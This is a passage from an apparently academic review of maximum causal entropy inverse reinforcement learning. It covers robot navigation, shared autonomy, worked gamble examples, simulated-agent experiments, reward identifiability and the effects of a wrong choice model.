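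Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) stay closer to the 2009 approach. Their robot learns a map of costs from a few demonstrations, using the shape of the scene and the paths of the people in it. A neural network computes the costs and is trained with a variant of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot samples a path based on these costs, and a separate controller follows the path while handling the crowd nearby, which covers part of the interaction that the 2009 model left out. Their aim is also similar, since they want the robot to extrapolate beyond the demonstrations instead of relying on hand-written social rules.

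### Helping someone whose goal is uncertain

The robot in the 2009 study used predictions to stay out of people's way, but the same inference can also help a robot assist someone. In 2012, Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell used it to predict which target on a screen a person was moving the cursor toward. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), by Shervin Javdani, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Bagnell, a robot acted on the inferred goal while a person was still steering it.

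Users controlled a robot arm with a joystick to grasp one of several objects, without telling the robot which one they wanted. The program used maximum entropy inverse optimal control to estimate the probability of each object from the user's inputs. An exact solution would account for what every future input might reveal about the goal, which takes too much computation. Hindsight optimization simplifies the problem by assuming that the robot will learn the true goal right after its next action. The program can then score each action for each object separately, based on how well the rest of the task would go, and choose the action with the best average score, weighted by the objects' probabilities.

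Suppose the user is equally likely to want either of two cups. Moving the arm forward reduces the remaining cost by 1 for both cups, while moving it left reduces the cost by 1 for the left cup and increases it by 1 for the right cup. Moving forward therefore reduces the expected cost by 1 and moving left doesn't change it, so the arm moves forward before it is clear which cup the user wants.

The researchers compared this with a simpler method that predicts one goal and, once confidence in the prediction is high enough, blends the robot's movement toward that goal with the user's command. With hindsight optimization, users finished faster and needed less joystick input. But their ratings of the two systems were mixed, and they described a trade-off between finishing quickly and staying in control of the arm.

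## Theory and simulated agents: maximum causal entropy

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues extended the 2008 path model from road maps, where each turn leads to one known street, to decisions where chance intervenes between one choice and the next. A doctor who orders a test, for example, doesn't know what it will find and chooses the next step only after seeing the result. They tested the extension on simulated agents, whose goals the researchers had set.

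### Why ordinary entropy fails when chance intervenes

Suppose hikers decide at breakfast whether to pack a coat, and it may rain at noon. They might pack one on 80% of rainy days and 30% of dry days, perhaps because they have read the forecast. A model can fit records of these choices by making the breakfast decision depend on the noon weather, but hikers can't follow that rule because they don't yet know whether it will rain. Conditional random fields, a widely used family of maximum entropy models, allow this kind of dependence on later information. The dependence is harmless when a program labels the words of a sentence, because the program has the whole sentence from the start.

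The fix is to restrict what each action may depend on. Both of the following are products over all the time steps t:

- Conditional probability, P(actions | states), multiplies the terms P(action at t | earlier actions, all states from start to finish).
- Causally conditioned probability, P(actions ‖ states), multiplies the terms P(action at t | earlier actions, states up to t).

Causal entropy is the expected value of −log P(actions ‖ states). It adds up the uncertainty of each action given what has happened by then. Conditional entropy also takes future states into account, which can only reduce uncertainty, so causal entropy is never lower than conditional entropy.

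One could also maximize the entropy of the whole sequence of states and actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this total equals the causal entropy plus the uncertainty of the random events, so maximizing it favors actions with unpredictable results. For example, an agent with no rewards might choose between an action with one certain outcome and an action that leads to either of two outcomes with equal chance. Maximizing the total gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, so the random action gets two thirds, whereas maximizing causal entropy gives each action one half.

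The principle of maximum causal entropy is to choose the action probabilities with the highest causal entropy among all those that match the observed feature totals. It assumes that the dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action) are known.

### Working backward from the last decision

As in the 2008 model, Lagrange's method puts a price on each feature, and the prices become the weights of a reward function. The solution has three parts, which a program computes from the last time step back to the first:

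- action value = reward + expected soft value of the next state
- soft value of a state = log of the sum of e^(action value) over the available actions
- action probability = e^(action value − soft value)

If the soft value were the largest action value, this would be the standard method for finding an optimal policy. The log-sum-exp is always larger than the maximum. For two actions worth 0 each, it is log 2, or about 0.69. The extra amount is a bonus for keeping both actions possible, and Gleave and Toyer describe the modeled person as maximizing reward plus such a bonus.

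The program learns the weights by feature matching, as before. Ziebart and colleagues show that the problem is convex in the causally conditioned probabilities, so standard search methods find the best weights.

### A gamble

Suppose a person chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that leads with equal chance to a state worth 2 or a state worth −4. In the causal model, the gamble's value is its average, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1. The person therefore chooses the gamble with probability e^(−1) / (e^0 + e^(−1)), or 26.9%.

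The older approach, which Ziebart and colleagues call a latent conditional random field, weights each complete path by its probability under the dynamics times e^(reward), then sums over the future states. The value of the gamble becomes log(0.5 × e^2 + 0.5 × e^(−4)), or about 1.31, and its probability rises to 78.7%. Almost all of the sum comes from the good outcome. In effect, the model treats the person as able to choose that outcome, with a penalty of −log 0.5, about 0.69, subtracted from its reward of 2, which leaves 1.31.

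Making the bad outcome far worse hardly changes the older approach's prediction. If that outcome is worth −100, the older approach still gives the gamble a probability of 78.7%, while the gamble's causal value falls to −49 and its probability under the causal approach is practically zero. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, in which a risky shortcut can look better than a longer but certain path to the goal.

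The error also distorts what a program infers about goals. Suppose real people take the gamble 26.9% of the time, and the program is given the bad outcome's value, −4, but has to estimate the good outcome's value. The causal model recovers the correct value of 2. The older approach can match the 26.9% rate only with a value of about −0.33, which would mean that people slightly dislike the good outcome.

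Snoswell and colleagues partly defend the older formula. The 2008 derivation relied on a heuristic argument, but they derive the formula rigorously as the distribution over paths that stays closest to the dynamics while matching the observed features. That distribution can still change the odds of chance events. In the example, the formula implies that more than 99% of gambles succeed, although the true chance is 50%, so it is hard to read as a description of someone who can choose actions but can't control chance.

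### The worst-case guarantee

Ziebart and colleagues justify the principle partly with a theorem about prediction. A forecaster announces probabilities for the actions, and an adversary then picks the true behavior, subject to the known dynamics and feature totals, to maximize the forecaster's log-loss (the negative of the log-likelihood). The maximum causal entropy distribution minimizes this worst-case loss.

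With two actions and no other information, the forecaster should assign 50% to each, which guarantees a loss of 0.69. A forecast of 90% and 10% has a lower loss if the first action occurs, but a loss of 2.30 if the second does. The latent conditional random field has no such guarantee when chance is involved.

The theorem assumes that the modeler knows the dynamics and the true expected feature totals, but not that people are rational. A small sample gives only approximate totals, so Ziebart and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a model with better information about people can still predict them more accurately. It also doesn't show that the weights represent anyone's reasons, since they could minimize the worst-case loss without doing so.

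### Where the two models agree

When every action has a single certain outcome, the causal model and the 2008 path model are the same. The price of a certain outcome is log 1, or zero, so the two formulas for the action value agree. Multiplying the action probabilities along a path then makes the intermediate soft values cancel:

P(path) = e^(total reward − soft value of the start)

The soft value of the start is the log of the sum of e^(total reward) over all paths, which gives the 2008 formula. In the earlier five-road example, the sum over all routes from S was 0.325, so the soft value of S is log 0.325, or about −1.12. The turn toward P has an action value of log 0.225, or about −1.49. The probability of taking that turn is therefore e^(−1.49 + 1.12), or about 69%, as before.

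Each turn in the Pittsburgh road model had only one possible outcome, so the taxi results support the causal model as much as the path model. But they provide no evidence for the causal model's treatment of chance, which only tasks with random events can test.

### Three tests on generated behavior

The 2010 study used three such tasks. The first was to keep a simulated helicopter hovering. The researchers took a controller that was optimal for a known cost function, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. Maximum margin planning and the causal model each learned a cost function from these flights. The researchers then built the best controller for each learned function and scored it on the true one. The maximum margin controller did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The causal controller did at least as well as the recorded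 flights, and often better.

This shows that a program can learn a useful cost function from imperfect behavior. But the task suited the method, because the researchers knew that the true cost was quadratic and the imperfections were random noise around an optimal controller.

The second task was a game of pursuit with three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent had a mobility (the probability that an attempted move would succeed) between 0.2 and 1, and a reward between −1 and 1 for sharing a cell with each of the others. The researchers drew six random settings, computed optimal strategies for a range of planning horizons and had the agents mix them. In certain games, one evader helped its pursuer corner a more desirable evader to be spared itself.

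In each setting, the models learned from five sequences of 40 steps and predicted a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted better than the latent conditional random field, which Ziebart and colleagues attribute to the older model's unrealistic treatment of chance. This is the most direct test of the new principle, but the agents computed their strategies with the correct odds, and people who overrate their luck might behave more as the older model assumes.

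For the third task, a simulated mechanic had to fix a car that wouldn't start. The mechanic could test a part to learn its condition or repair it, and each action had a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration. An honest mechanic would minimize the owner's cost, an overbooked one would minimize time, and a less ethical one would maximize profit. The researchers generated behavior for a fixed set of weights by adding random noise to each action's value and choosing the action with the highest total.

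The causal model beat a Markov model that counted past actions, even with a tenth of the training data, and its error rate soon reached the minimum the noise allowed. The noise was Gaussian, which is not exactly what the causal model assumes, so the result is modest evidence that small departures from the assumed choice rule do little harm to prediction. The experiment doesn't test the causal model's treatment of chance, because it was compared only with the Markov model.

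Simulated agents have an advantage over people because their true rewards are known. The study used this knowledge only in the helicopter task and judged the other two tasks by predictions alone. The researchers also wrote the rule that turned the agents' rewards into actions, so none of the tasks can show whether people choose by a similar rule.

In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues tried an earlier version of their approach on human activities other than movement, using a survey of how 12,248 Americans spent a day. They measured how many bits a model needed to encode one person's activities, where fewer is better. Their model needed 118.3 bits, and a Markov model needed 122.6. Their model also used age, gender and time of day, which may account for the small gain.

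### Games with several players

The 2013 journal article presents maximum causal entropy as a general method for estimating an unknown process that interacts with a known one, and applies it to single decision-makers and to games. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey had already extended the method to games in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (2011). A correlated equilibrium is a joint plan from which no player gains by deviating, like the one traffic lights create. Most games have many such equilibria, and the method picks the most uncertain one.

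In 100 random three-player games, the researchers used each of seven kinds of equilibrium to predict the others. The maximum causal entropy version had the lowest average log-loss, 1.97 bits against 2.52 to 2.83 for the others, and never gave zero probability to something that happened. The test included no human players. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, addressed the inverse problem of recovering players' rewards from their behavior.

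### Different rewards, same behavior

Suppose a commuter regularly takes a ferry to an island. One model assigns a reward of 3 to the crossing and 0 to visiting the island, while another assigns 0 to the crossing and 3 to the visit. As long as the ferry always goes to the island, both models give every choice the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But if the operator reroutes the ferry to another harbor, the models give different probabilities that the commuter will still board.

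Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They assume that a person follows the soft choice rule exactly and that the observer knows every action probability. The observer can then assign any soft value V to each state and compute rewards that produce exactly the observed behavior:

reward = log P(action) + V(state) − discount × expected V(next state)

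This is the recursion solved for the reward, with a discount factor for future rewards. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so behavior provides only 30 independent numbers, and the 10 soft values can be chosen freely.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that rewards that depend only on the state are easier to identify from behavior, which under certain dynamics determines them up to a constant.

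The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting behavior in the same environment, because all these rewards give the same predictions. A short list of features also narrows the possible rewards, since weights for 22 kinds of road and turn usually can't reproduce every reward that the formula allows. But the result then depends on the list being right, and behavior alone can't confirm that it is.

Cao and colleagues offer a way to improve predictions in changed environments. An observer can recover the rewards up to a constant by watching behavior under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or two discount rates, as long as the rewards stay the same. For example, the observer could watch the commuter before and after the ferry changes its route. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the recovered rewards. Tran and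 colleagues found little before-and-after evidence of this kind in studies of route choice.

Recovering the reward fully may not be necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee that a learned reward will transfer, even if the data don't identify it completely. The problem can be harder in games. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that exact recovery can be impossible from observations of one fixed pair of strategies, and aims instead for a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic responses.

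### Preferences or mistakes

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows how people turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behavior as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is the process, mistakes included, that turns the reward into actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

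The commuter may want to reach the island and choose well, want to avoid it and always choose the worst available action, or want nothing and board out of habit. All three explanations fit, and a new ferry route doesn't rule any of them out. If the commuter stops boarding, the perverse planner with the opposite reward still predicts that. Varied environments therefore can't show what the commuter wants, although they could when the planner was known.

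Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the odd explanations can't be rejected as needlessly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, they find that a reasonable account of a person needs a description of both the preferences and the biases, whereas "does whatever this behavior is" needs only the behavior. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length. Part of this argument is only semi-formal, since it depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as one.

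They conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which they can't derive from behavior alone. People clearly have some, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Other researchers have assumed particular kinds of bias, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred these together with preferences. Maximum causal entropy relies on a similar assumption, that people mostly choose better actions and deviate from them at random. Its predictions can succeed even if this assumption is false, but its weights can be read as goals only if the assumption is roughly true.

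### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) analyze how far real behavior can depart from the standard choice rules, including maximum causal entropy, before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Some errors are harmless, such as when a person chooses more or less randomly than the model assumes. The learned reward is then a rescaled version of the true one, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

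False beliefs cause larger errors in the inferred rewards. Suppose the person facing the gamble believes that the chance of success is 90%. The gamble then seems worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the person takes it about 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the person knows the true odds has to explain this through the rewards and infers that winning is worth 6.8 instead of 2. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses this uncertainty by examining which actions in new situations are compatible with the observed behavior, without settling on one account of the agent's beliefs.

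The record may also lack something the person knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a medical decision can look like a mistake even though it was close to optimal given what the clinician could observe. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the actions look optimal.

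People can also overlook things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention on a course with cones, parked cars and ice. To test how well standard inverse reinforcement learning could account for their driving, the researchers let it add a reward for driving over ice. This model could fit the behavior of drivers who fail to notice the ice, but it would represent their inattention as a preference.

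According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), people also improve with practice, but earlier methods for inferring preferences assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. The newest of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, for example, were probably still learning the city.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that whenever the assumed choice rule is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* gives a more favorable result for mild errors. If a reward close to the true one explains the behavior, acting on the learned reward in new settings works about as well as the person's own way of choosing, apart from estimation error. This result helps less with the overconfident gambler, because a program acting on the inferred value of 6.8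 would gamble just as often.
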